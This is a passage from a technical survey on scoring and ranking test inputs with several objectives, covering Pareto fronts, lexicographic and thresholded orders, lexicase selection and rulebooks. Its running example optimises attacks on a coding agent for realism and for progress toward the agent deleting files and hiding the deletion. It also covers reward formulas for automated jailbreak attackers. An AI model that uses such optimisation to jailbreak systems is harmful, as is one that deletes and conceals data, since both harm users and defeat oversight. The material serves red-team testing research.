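| Third gear, at most 2,500 rpm | 14 and 20 | 20 | 20 |
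| Third gear, at most 2,400 rpm | 4 and 7 | 19 | 6 |
| Third gear, at most 2,300 rpm | 0 and 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Reach 100 km/h, then slow to 65 | 12 and 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Fuel control | 4 and 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Wind turbine | 10 and 16 | 20 | 19 |

Ranking helped most where the requirements had very different units and were hard to satisfy together. It made little difference in the task of reaching 100 km/h and then slowing down, where both requirements concern speed. When the minimum failed at 2,300 rpm, the search usually got stuck before its time ran out, because the gear margin, which was hard to improve, had come to determine the score.

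The choice of objective matters in the hardest task. The search succeeded nine times when the objective was the engine limit but never when it was the gear requirement. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the requirement that looks hardest, but the tester has to guess beforehand which one that is.

Zhang and colleagues work on one condition at a time, using a bandit algorithm, which divides attempts between options while learning which ones bring the highest rewards. Here the reward is the fraction by which the search has reduced a condition's margin since it first tried that condition, so the units cancel out. If both conditions must hold at once, the program measures the engine's margin only at moments when the car is already fast enough, and vice versa. Each condition must therefore be fairly easy to meet alone, or there would be no such moments. The method's performance hardly changed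 when they multiplied a system's output by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

### Multiplying the scores of a reply

Judges of language models usually give marks from zero upwards, so testers can multiply them. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from June 2026, uses a judge that gives each reply whole-number marks from 0 to 10 for relevance to the attacker's goal (*a*), harm (*c*) and detail (*d*). The attacker's reward is

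reward = *a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200

| Reply | a | c | d | Reward | Product of all three / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, harmful and detailed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relevant and detailed but harmless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Relevant and harmful but vague | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harmful and detailed but off the subject | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly good on all three | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

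A harmless answer can therefore earn 0.50, slightly more than an answer that scores 7 out of 10 on everything. Relevance is essential, but harm and detail can substitute for each other because the formula adds them. The paper acknowledges that a reply must be on topic and "either harmful or detailed". High-scoring harmless answers may be rare in practice, since a reply that fully serves a harmful goal is seldom harmless.

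Training stops a conversation early and counts it as a success once the reward exceeds 0.9. With whole-number marks, that requires 10 for relevance and at least 19 for harm and detail combined. A reply must therefore have all three qualities to end the conversation this way, although the reward gives partial credit to replies that lack one.

The attacker's prompt has its own score with the same structure, in which faithfulness to the goal is the multiplier. The program normalises the reply score and the prompt score separately, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. Adding them means one score can again compensate for the other, so a good prompt can earn credit even if the system under test refuses. The paper includes the prompt score partly for this reason, because the reply score gives little guidance early in training.

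The reply reward adapts one from *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also multiplies relevance by the sum of harm and detail. When Feng and colleagues removed relevance from the reward, the average success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, although the systems under test refused less often. The attacker had shifted towards questions that the systems were more likely to answer. When the attacker was rewarded only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask entirely harmless questions, so no attack succeeded even though the systems refused nothing.

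These results show that relevance has to be in the reward, but not that multiplying by it works better than adding it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* doesn't show this either, because all its experiments kept the products. They tested removing the separate normalisation, changing how often training switched between attacker and defender, and removing the attacker's head start. The most direct evidence is still the 2024 work on diverse red teaming, where multiplying the rewards worked best.

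### Flat regions

If the agent refuses a request outright, *H* is 0 and so is the product, whatever the value of *R*. A tester who raised *R* from 0.2 to 0.9 would see no change in the score. This matters when the agent refuses most early attempts, as it did in the *T-MAP* experiments.

The minimum can stay the same when one score rises, even if no score is zero. If B's *H* rises from 0.45 to 0.90 while its *R* stays at 0.45, its minimum remains 0.45, but its product doubles from 0.20 to 0.41.

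The minimum becomes less informative as conditions are added, as Akazaki and colleagues show with four waves that must all peak at the same moment. The minimum is 0 whether three waves are at 1 and one is at 0, or one is at 1 and three are at 0, although the first case is closer to having all four waves peak together. The product is also 0 in both cases.

In another example from Akazaki and colleagues, a program counts inputs that fall within a narrow band and resets the count to zero when an input falls outside it. If the last of six inputs misses, the final score does not reflect the first five. A search guided by that score alone failed in all ten trials. The researchers then gave the search the intermediate steps and the rule that a run can succeed only if every step does. One version of this method succeeded in seven trials and another in five.

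The same approach helped less with the waves. The ordinary search succeeded in five of ten trials, and the two assisted versions succeeded in six and five, though the assisted versions needed about half as many simulations. Someone also has to supply the intermediate steps, and Akazaki and colleagues leave open how to find them in general.

### Small floors and smooth minimums

Adding a small amount, such as 0.05, to each score before multiplying keeps the product from getting stuck at zero. Two refused requests with *R* values of 0.2 and 0.9 then score 0.013 and 0.048, so the search can rank the more ordinary one higher.

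However, the floor again lets a high score on one objective partly make up for a low score on the other. An ordinary request that the agent handles perfectly now scores 1.05 × 0.05, or 0.053. An attack with 0.15 on both objectives scores only 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.040, even though it has made some progress towards deletion. A larger floor makes the rule behave more like a sum, and with a floor above about 1.1, A and C would beat B again.

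Replacing any score below 0.05 with 0.05 would also avoid a zero, but it would create a new flat region, where an attack that raised *H* from 0 to 0.04 would get no credit.

A *smooth minimum* stays close to the lower score but also responds to the higher one. A common formula is

smooth minimum = −(1/*k*) × ln(e^(−*kR*) + e^(−*kH*))

where ln is the natural logarithm and a larger *k* brings the result closer to the true minimum. With *k* = 10, raising B's *H* from 0.45 to 0.90 increases its score from 0.38 to 0.45. The tester has to choose *k*, however, and if it is below about 0.63, A and C beat B. The scale problem also remains, since an engine margin of −1,780 still overwhelms a speed margin of −20.

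Smoothing can also give the score the wrong sign, which matters when the sign determines whether a run counts. If both margins are 0.05, both conditions hold, but with *k* = 10 the smooth minimum is about −0.02. The search could then discard a successful attack unless a separate oracle checks the original margins.

*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) suggests adding the robustness values when a requirement has many clauses that are easy to break one at a time but hard to break together, because the sum reflects progress on any of them. But if one value rises while another falls by the same amount, the sum doesn't show that one condition has moved further from being met.

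## Strict priority: comparing attacks one objective at a time

A tester can avoid combining *R* and *H* by ranking attacks from highest to lowest score on one objective and using the other only to break ties. This is a *lexicographic order*, named after dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. With more than two objectives, each one matters only if the attacks tie on all the earlier ones.

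| Order | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| *R*, then *H* | E, A, B, D, C |
| *H*, then *R* | C, B, D, A, E |
| *R* up to 0.4, then *H* | B, D, A, E, C |

Putting *R* first makes E the best attack because its request is 0.01 more ordinary than A's, although A brings the agent five times as far towards deletion. Fine-grained scores rarely tie, so *H* would almost never affect the ranking, and the search would keep refining requests that have no effect on the agent. Putting *H* first instead selects C, which hardly any real user would send.

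### Thresholds

B comes first if realism counts only up to 0.4. The program lowers any *R* above 0.4 to 0.4, so A, B, D and E tie on *R* and it ranks them by *H*. C has an *R* of 0.10 and ranks below all four. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such thresholds as the values beyond which the user does not care about improvement.

The winner depends on the threshold:

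| Threshold on *R* | Winner |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | C |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.45 | B |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.90 | A |
| Above 0.90 | E |

Every attack on the Pareto front ranks first at some threshold, including B, which no weighted sum can select. This is true for any set of attacks, because when the threshold equals an attack's own *R*, another attack can rank above it only if it has at least the same *R* and a higher *H*. That other attack would dominate the first, so the first could not be on the front.

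A threshold is also easier to choose than a weight. The tester can read requests with different values of *R* and decide which ones an ordinary user might send, without working out how much realism to give up for a given amount of progress towards deletion. The choice still matters, since moving the threshold from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the winner from B to A.

A thresholded lexicographic order also avoids the plateau in Rahn and colleagues' scoring rule. It ranks queries below the threshold by how close they are to it, so the search can approach the threshold gradually.

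### Checking the constraints first

Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a widely applicable version of this idea. He calls a candidate feasible if it meets every constraint, and compares two candidates by three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller constraint violation wins.

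Deb's rules give a lexicographic order with the size of the violation as the first objective. All feasible candidates tie on it at zero, and the ordinary objective then separates them. Two infeasible candidates with equal violations stay tied. With "*R* is at least 0.4" as the constraint and *H* as the objective, the rules rank the five attacks B, D, A, E, C, the same order the threshold gave.

Deb wanted to replace penalties, which subtract a weighted amount from a candidate's score for each broken constraint. He showed their weakness on a standard engineering problem, finding the cheapest welded beam that meets five constraints. With a penalty weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs never found a feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With much larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but the search settled around the first one it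 found, so a run's best design was usually more than 50% away from the optimum.

On nine test problems, Deb's method repeatedly came closer to the optimum than earlier published results. The comparison rules may not be the only reason, because he also added a technique for keeping the feasible candidates varied.

The rules can also save work, because the program doesn't have to calculate the objective for an infeasible candidate. For example, a judge can read a request before it goes to the agent, so the tester only has to run the agent on requests that are ordinary enough. Petri's realism filter saves runs in a similar way.

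Deb also gives a formula that turns the rules into one number. In the higher-is-better version, a feasible attack scores its *H*, and an infeasible attack scores the lowest *H* among the feasible attacks in the batch, minus its shortfall on the constraint. E has the lowest feasible *H*, 0.02, and C falls 0.30 short of the required realism, so C scores −0.28. C's score may change from batch to batch, but it is always lower than the score of any feasible attack in the same batch.

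If there are several constraints, Deb puts the violations on a common scale and adds them up. The total has the weaknesses of any sum, but it only affects the ranking of infeasible candidates.

Mixing the objective back into the scores of infeasible candidates can mislead the search. Doyle-Finch and Freitas describe GeCo, a program that looks for small changes to a rejected loan application that would get it approved. Lower scores are better. If the model gives approval a probability *p* above 0.5, the score is the size of the change. Otherwise the score is

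size of change + 1 + (1 − *p*)

Adding 1 to the score of every failed attempt keeps it behind every successful one, provided that the size of the change runs from 0 to 1. But the score can still get worse as an application moves closer to approval. If the original application has a *p* of 0.2, it scores 1.8. A change of size 0.3 that raises *p* to 0.4 scores 1.9, which is worse. Deb's rules would rank the changed application higher because they don't count the size of the change until the application succeeds.

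### Two reasons for putting an objective first

A tester may put one objective first because it matters more, or because the other objectives are meaningless until the first reaches a certain level. These two reasons can lead to opposite orders.

Suppose the tester also wants to know whether the agent hides the deletion from the user, and considers this the worst part of the behaviour. The search still has to put deletion first, even though concealment matters more. An agent can't hide a deletion it hasn't made, so if concealment came first, almost every early run would get the same score for it and the search would have no guidance. Once the search has found some deletions, the tester can sort them by how thoroughly the agent hid them.

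Neither reason applies to *R* and *H*. A tester can measure both for any request and needs both to be high, so a strict order between them is arbitrary, which is why it selects such lopsided attacks. The threshold works better because it makes realism a pass-or-fail requirement.

### Nested scores for a lane change

The strict order that Hauer and colleagues built for their highway autopilot in 2019 shows both the uses and the drawbacks of nesting. They wanted the autopilot to move into the middle lane behind one car (car 2) while another (car 1) moved into the same lane behind the autopilot. Among the runs where this happened, they looked for the worst breach of the safe distance to car 2.

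Their score checks these goals one after another. The first row that fits a run determines the run's score, and lower scores are better. The last column gives invented examples.

| What happened in the run | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot did not change lanes | Infinity | Infinity |
| It changed lanes ahead of car 2 | 100,000 + metres ahead | 20 m ahead: 100,020 |
| Car 1 changed lanes ahead of the autopilot | 10,000 + metres ahead | 15 m ahead: 10,015 |
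| The lane changes did not coincide | 1,000 + seconds between their midpoints | 4 s apart: 1,004 |
| All the goals were met | Smallest value of (distance − safe distance) | 3 m too close: −3 |

Each added constant, called an *offset*, must be larger than any score the rows below it can produce, so that success at a later goal cannot make up for failing an earlier one. The distances and times give the search something to improve within every row except the first.

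The lane change comes first because the other goals mean nothing without it. The safe distance matters most to the tester, but it comes last because it is only worth measuring once the cars are carrying out the right manoeuvre.

The order of the three middle goals has no such justification. Any of them can be met while the others fail, and none is plainly more important. Suppose that in one run the autopilot changes lanes two metres ahead of car 2 and everything else is right. In another, it changes lanes behind car 2, but car 1 is 15 metres too far forward and four seconds out. The first run scores 100,002 and the second 10,015, so the search prefers the second, even though a slightly different starting position might be enough to fix the first.

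Hauer and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the goals as separate scores and compares runs by Pareto dominance. On the three middle goals, the first run scores (2, 0, 0) and the second (0, 15, 4), so neither dominates and the search can keep both. This version still keeps the real dependencies between goals, because all the other goals get a very bad score if the autopilot doesn't change lanes, and the safe distance gets an infinite score until all the others are met. Other schemes also keep the priorities the tester can justify and leave the remaining pairs of goals unranked.

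Hauer and colleagues wrote such fitness functions for 24 types of collision and near-collision from a large study of everyday driving, which shows that the method can describe a wide range of traffic situations. The paper doesn't compare nested scores with other scores, so it doesn't show that nested scores find more failures. Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner (2021) later adapted the method from highways to intersections in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*.

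### Approach level and branch distance

An earlier form of nested scoring comes from the testing of ordinary programs, where a tester often wants an input that makes the program run a particular line of code. To reach that line, the program may have to pass several conditions, each nested inside the one before. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) describes the two standard measures of how close an input comes to reaching the line. The *approach level* counts the conditions on the way to the target that the program has not yet reached. The *branch distance* measures how far the values were from satisfying the condition where the program branched away from the target.

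*SHIFT* combines them into a single score, where lower is better and zero means that the program took the wanted branch:

score = approach level + (1 − 1.001^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the branch distance. The term in brackets is always below 1, so a difference of one approach level outweighs any difference in branch distance.

Suppose a line runs only if *x* is at least 100 and a nested condition, *y* equals 42, also holds. With *x* = 90 and *y* = 42, the program fails the outer condition by 10 and never reaches the inner one, so the score is about 1.01. With *x* = 150 and *y* = 1,000, it reaches the inner condition and misses by 958, so the score is about 0.62. The second input's lower score ranks it higher, although the first already has the right value of *y*. This order reflects the program's structure, not the tester's priorities, because the program checks *y* only if *x* is large enough.

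Adding a term means recalculating the offset. *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022), which tests programs in a visual language for beginners, adds a third measure that also runs from 0 to 1. The two smaller terms could then together outweigh a difference of one approach level, so the formula multiplies the approach level by 2.

### When one number can hold the order

These sums work because the approach level is a whole number. In general, one number can represent a lexicographic order if the first objective has finitely many levels and the second has a limited range. For example, if a judge marks realism in whole numbers from 1 to 10, the score 2 × mark + *H* ranks attacks by mark first and *H* second. Without the factor of 2, a mark of 7 with an *H* of 1 would tie with a mark of 8 with an *H* of 0.

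If *R* and *H* can take any value between 0 and 1, no such formula exists, however complicated. The economist Gérard Debreu published this result in 1954. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof by contradiction, which goes as follows for *R* and *H*:

1. Suppose there is a score *u*(*R*, *H*) that always ranks attacks by *R* first and *H* second.
2. For each value *r* of realism, *u*(*r*, 1) must be greater than *u*(*r*, 0). The scores for that value therefore span an interval on the number line.
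3. If *s* is greater than *r*, then *u*(*s*, 0) must be greater than *u*(*r*, 1). The intervals for different values of realism therefore never overlap.
4. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, and no two intervals share one. Each value of realism thus has a fraction of its own.
5. But it is possible to number all fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, while it is impossible to number all the values between 0 and 1. There aren't enough fractions, so no such score exists.

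For any fixed set of attacks, a weighted sum can put realism, *R*, strictly first if its weight *w* is large enough. However, the search may then find two attacks whose realism differs by less than that of any pair in the set. For a difference of 0.001 in *R* to outweigh any difference in *H*, *w* has to exceed 0.999, and a smaller difference requires a larger weight.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so some encoding is always possible, but a search that only compares attacks doesn't need one. It can store the pair (*R*, *H*) and compare the entries in turn. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) showed that economists can represent preferences this way, using a list of numbers in lexicographic order instead of a single number. Debreu's result is more of an obstacle for methods that require a single reward, such as most reinforcement learning. Even where an encoding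 exists, a large offset can cause problems for an optimiser that uses the size of the differences between scores, not just their ranking.

### Tolerances can lead in a circle

A tester can stop E from beating A by treating small differences as ties. The largest difference that still counts as a tie is the *tolerance*. Doyle-Finch and Freitas say that people usually set it between 0.01 and 0.05 for objectives that run from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, A and E tie on realism, and A wins because it has the higher *H*.

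This seems harmless, but it can produce a ranking with no best attack. Consider three new attacks:

| Attack | *R* | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.82 | 0.3 |

X and Y differ by 0.04 in realism, so they tie on it and Y wins on *H*. Z beats Y in the same way. But X and Z differ by 0.08, which is more than the tolerance, so X beats Z on realism. No single score can represent this cycle, because Y would have to score higher than X, X higher than Z, and Z higher than Y.

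Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. In his example, an employer hires the applicant with the higher intelligence score, but if the scores are close, hires the more experienced applicant. He notes that the rule is especially appealing when the first score is unreliable.

Tversky also showed that people make circular choices in practice. He offered students pairs of gambles in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning, ranging from $4.00 at 11 in 24 to $5.00 at 7 in 24. Of 18 students, he selected eight whose first choices suggested that they ignored small differences in probability. Over five weekly sessions, six of the eight made circular choices, and the pattern was statistically significant for five. They tended to take the higher prize when the chances were similar and the better chance when the chances were far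 apart. One student described this rule exactly but did not think it led to circular choices.

A search program that builds on one attack at a time, replacing it whenever a new attack wins the comparison, can gradually drift towards unrealistic attacks. Realism could fall from 0.90 to 0.50 in ten steps of 0.04, and the program would treat every step as a tie on realism. If it then tried the original attack again, that attack would win and the process could start over.

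There are several ways to prevent circles, and they pick different winners:

| Rule | Winner among X, Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Group *R* into fixed bins 0.05 wide, then compare *H* | X |
| Count *R* only up to 0.8, then compare *H* | Z |
| Keep the attacks within 0.05 of the highest *R*, then compare *H* | Y |

Fixed bins put X between 0.90 and 0.95, Y between 0.85 and 0.90, and Z between 0.80 and 0.85, so X wins outright. Since there are finitely many bins, one number can represent the order. But the boundaries are arbitrary. Attacks with an *R* of 0.899 and 0.901 fall into different bins, while attacks with an *R* of 0.851 and 0.899 count as equal.

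A threshold avoids circular rankings because it replaces each attack's *R* with another fixed number before any comparison. It suits a tester who can say how much realism is enough. But it ignores differences in realism above that point, so it can favour Z even though X is clearly more ordinary.

Measuring the tolerance from the best attack always produces a winner from a given group, but the winner depends on which other attacks are in the group. Suppose the search finds a request with an *R* of 0.92 that has no effect on the agent. The cut-off rises from 0.85 to 0.87 and excludes Y, so X now wins, although neither X nor Y has changed.

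### Strict priority in a search for counterfactuals

Doyle-Finch and Freitas's 2025 evolutionary search uses this last kind of tolerance. It looks for *counterfactuals*, altered versions of an input that would have led a model to a different decision, such as approving a loan it had refused. This is similar to finding a test attack, because the altered input has to change the outcome and still look plausible.

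The search has four objectives: validity (whether the decision changes), distance from the original input, the number of features changed, and plausibility. Validity always comes first and plausibility last. Doyle-Finch and Freitas found no natural order for the other two, so they tried both orders.

To choose between candidates, the program finds the best score on the first objective and keeps every candidate within 0.01 of it. It repeats this with each objective in turn until one candidate remains. If several remain after the last objective, it goes through the objectives again with no tolerance, then chooses at random among any that are still tied.

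Circles can still occur, because the program chooses parents from two candidates at a time, and with only two, measuring from the best is the same as comparing the pair. It compares the whole remaining population at once only at the end of the search.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas compared their method with an existing Pareto search that used the same objectives. They tested three kinds of model on five datasets, with two definitions of validity. One definition also rewarded *resilience*, meaning that the new decision should still hold if a changed feature moves further in the same direction. The table gives averages over all 30 experiments.

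| Measure | Pareto search | Priority: distance second | Priority: number of changes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions per experiment | 4,052 | 59 | 59 |
| Valid solutions | 45% | 94% | 94% |
| Distance (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Features changed | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

The large difference in validity overstates the priority method's advantage. That method returns one solution per run, while the Pareto search returns its whole front, including candidates that leave the decision unchanged. A user can easily discard these invalid candidates and still have far more valid solutions to choose from. The Pareto search's lower distance is also hard to interpret, because invalid candidates don't have to change the decision and so can stay close to the original.

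Direct comparisons don't show which method is better, because each did better by the standard it was built to meet. In about 90% of pairs, neither solution dominated the other. The Pareto search's solution dominated in 8–9% and the priority method's in about 0.5%. When Doyle-Finch and Freitas judged the same kinds of pairs by strict priority, their own method won 82% or 88% of the time, depending on the order. Both methods used settings that the Pareto search's developers had tuned for it, which gave the Pareto search an advantage.

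Swapping the second and third objectives had a small effect in the expected direction. When the number of changes came second instead of third, it fell from 1.73 to 1.58, and the distance rose from 0.058 to 0.061. At least in these results, a tester who put the lower priorities in the wrong order would have lost little.

Putting validity first didn't guarantee valid solutions. In the hardest case, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) trained on credit data, only about 43% of the priority method's solutions were valid under the plain definition, compared with 17% of the Pareto search's.

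The tolerance probably caused some of the other failures. A candidate is valid if the model gives the wanted decision a probability of at least 0.5, and the plain validity score is the shortfall from 0.5. A candidate with a probability of 0.495 has a shortfall of 0.005, so it ties with a valid one and can win by being closer to the original. The figures for random forests on diabetes data fit this explanation. In one version, 15% of the solutions were invalid, but the average shortfall over all solutions was 0.001, so the invalid ones missed by less than 0.01 on average.

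Rewarding resilience gives many valid candidates a score far better than zero, which puts them well beyond the tolerance. With this change, the share of valid solutions rose from 89% to 98%. A tester can avoid the problem more directly by allowing no tolerance on a condition that must hold.

### Lexicase selection: shuffling the order

If no order of objectives is justified, the program can use a different one each time. *Lexicase selection* does this when it chooses parents for the next round of an evolutionary search. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) credits Spector with introducing it in 2012. The method comes from *genetic programming*, which evolves programs or formulas and checks each one on many test cases. For every parent, the program shuffles the cases and takes them one by one, keeping only the candidates that do best on the current case. It stops when one candidate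 is left, or picks at random if several remain after the last case.

This gives a chance to specialists, which do very well on a few cases but badly on others and so would rank low on an average score. With *R* and *H* as the only two cases, however, it selects E half the time and C half the time, because each is the best on one objective, and it never selects B. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) states the general rule that lexicase can only select candidates that are at least as good as all others on some case.

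*Epsilon-lexicase* adds a tolerance, measured from the best candidate's score. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (Hernandez, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes versions that take the best score from the whole population from those that take it from the remaining candidates. A common choice of tolerance is the *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance of a score from the median. Among the five attacks, it is 0.35 for *R* and 0.30 for *H*.

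| Tolerance | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 from the best remaining | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation from the best remaining | 25% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.48 from the best remaining | 17% | 42% | 25% | 0 | 17% |
| 0.48 from the best in the population | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small tolerance selects A instead of E, but selecting B takes a tolerance of nearly half the scale. Measuring that tolerance from the best in the population works here because it amounts to two thresholds, an *R* of at least 0.43 and an *H* of at least 0.42, which only B meets.

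Lexicase is better suited to testing with many comparable cases. For example, if a tester tries each request in 50 codebases, no codebase has priority over the others, and a request that works unusually well in a few may be worth building on. Lexicase suits *R* and *H* less well because an attack needs both. Selecting A and C as parents could still help if the search combines their strengths, but the selection rule doesn't reward an attack for being reasonably good on both.

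Most evidence for lexicase comes from genetic programming, not test attacks. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) found that epsilon-lexicase, the version with a tolerance, greatly improved the search for accurate formulas. More recently, Hernandez and colleagues had language models choose and program the selection method, and the models in their best setup consistently chose epsilon-lexicase. On six problems, their version did about as well as a standard implementation and generally better than *tournament selection*, which picks a few candidates at random and keeps the one with the best overall score.

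*Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compares tournament selection with epsilon-lexicase, using only a tenth of the test cases in each round and changing which cases are used as the search goes on. Tournament selection did about as well as epsilon-lexicase and ran much faster. Without this sampling, it had been clearly worse on two of the three families of artificial problems. But in a larger comparison of 26 problems that Hernandez and colleagues describe, epsilon-lexicase with randomly chosen subsets of cases was the strongest combination overall.

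## Partial priority: rulebooks and combinations of violations

Hauer and colleagues had good reasons to check some of their lane-change goals before others, but no reason to rank the three middle goals against each other. A *rulebook* lets a tester rank goals only where there is a reason to, and leave the other pairs unranked. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks to specify how nuTonomy's self-driving cars should behave. Other researchers then used them to decide which of two failures is worse, and so which one a search should build on.

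### How a rulebook compares two runs

A rulebook consists of a set of rules and a priority relation between them. Each rule is a function that gives a run zero if the run complies and a larger number the worse the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds that a car spends above the limit. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, distinguishes three ways in which two rules can be related:

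- One has strict priority, as avoiding collisions has over using turn signals correctly.
- Both have equal rank, such as staying on the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane.
- They are incomparable, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

Under the rulebook, run *x* is at least as good as run *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. A smaller violation of one rule can make up for a larger violation of another only if the first rule has higher priority. This comparison is lexicographic if every pair of rules has a strict order, and it is Pareto dominance if no rule has priority over any other.

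Censi and colleagues give a small example in which a car meets an obstacle and can take one of four paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie in between, and neither has priority over the other. Paths b, c and d are all better than a, because they do better on the top rule and a does better only on length. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. Path b passes too close to the obstacle, while c and d leave the lane. No higher rule separates b from c or d, so b is unranked against both.

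A tester reads this order in reverse, with a as the worst failure. If the tester later decides that clearance matters more than lane keeping, the full order from best to worst is c, d, b, a. The opposite decision gives b, c, d, a. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a comparison the rulebook has already settled. A tester can therefore start with a few priorities and add more later.

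For the attacks on the coding agent, a rulebook with only *R* and *H* offers nothing new. If one objective comes first, it selects E or C, and if neither does, the whole Pareto front remains. A third objective changes this. Suppose the tester also prefers short requests, and B takes 300 words and D only 30. If the three objectives have no priorities, B no longer dominates D and the search has to keep both. If shortness ranks below *R* and *H*, B beats D again because it is better on both higher objectives. A, B and C remain unranked against each other, whatever their lengths.

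Unlike tolerances, rulebooks can't produce circular rankings. Censi and colleagues prove that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes without losing this property. Each rule gets a measure of risk, such as the average violation or the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, and a threshold below which all risks count as equal. Like the threshold on *R*, this replaces each result with a fixed number before any comparison.

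### A bandit search with priorities

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added rulebooks to VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with AI components. The tester describes a type of traffic scene with adjustable numbers, and a *sampler* chooses their values for each simulation. The new sampler is a bandit algorithm, like the one that Zhang and colleagues used to choose between conditions. It works like this:

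1. The sampler divides the range of each adjustable number into equal buckets and tries every bucket once.
2. After each simulation, it notes which rules the car broke, but not how badly.
3. It keeps a list of the worst combinations of broken rules so far. A new combination joins the list unless a worse one is already there, and it displaces any that are less bad. Unranked combinations stay on the list together.
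4. When a run produces a combination on the list, the buckets that supplied its values each earn a point.
5. For each adjustable number, the sampler picks the bucket with the highest total of reward + √(2 ln *t* / visits), then draws a random value from that bucket.

The reward comes from the bucket's points for combinations still on the list, and *t* is the number of rounds so far. The second term favours rarely visited buckets. In round 100, it is about 1.5 for a bucket with four visits and 0.5 for one with 40.

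Viswanadha and colleagues tried the sampler on a simulated junction, which the car under test and five other vehicles approach from random positions. Each of five rules requires the car to stay at least five metres from a different one of the other vehicles. The table shows how many rules the car broke in the search.

| Priorities | One simulation at a time | Five in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order of the five rules | 4 | 5 |
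| Partial order | 4 | 5 |
| None | 3 | 4 |

They also tried a single objective that counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five rules, and this search found no failures. One would expect this result from a yes/no score, but the search also used an older sampler that explores less, so the score may not be the only cause.

The advantage of having priorities is also uncertain, because it amounts to one extra broken rule in one scenario, and Viswanadha and colleagues report no repeats. All five rules require the same distance, so the order between them doesn't reflect any difference in harm. If the priorities did help, this may be because the sampler had fewer targets. Under a strict order the list never holds more than one combination, while without priorities it can hold as many as ten, each rewarding different buckets.

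### The error value

The 2021 sampler loses information whenever it finds a worse failure. Suppose five rules are in strict order, and the search finds a run that breaks the lower four, then a run that breaks only the top rule, which counts as worse. The sampler then deletes the first combination and its points, although the buckets that earned those points might help it find a run that breaks all five rules.

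*Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the list with a number called the *error value*. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software.) A rule with *m* lower-priority rules has a weight of 2^*m*, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. With five rules in strict order, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A run that breaks only the top rule scores 16, and a run that breaks the other four scores 15. The order is the same as before, but the sampler now gives both runs credit. A bucket's reward is roughly the average error value of the runs that used it, as a fraction of the maximum.

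Suppose that run *x* is a worse failure than run *y* when the rulebook considers only which rules each run breaks. Then *x* always has the higher error value. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any rule with *m* rules below it, and list those *m* rules so that each comes after any that are below it. The first has no rules below it, the second has at most one, the third at most two, and so on. Their weights are therefore at most 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(*m* − 1), which add up to 2^*m* − 1. So every rule weighs more than all the rules below it put together.
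2. Ignore the rules that both runs break, because they add the same amount to both error values.
3. Since *x* is the worse failure, it breaks at least one rule that *y* does not. Every rule that only *y* breaks lies below some rule that only *x* breaks.
4. Assign each rule that only *y* breaks to one such higher rule. By step 1, each higher rule weighs more than all the rules assigned to it, so *x* has the larger total.

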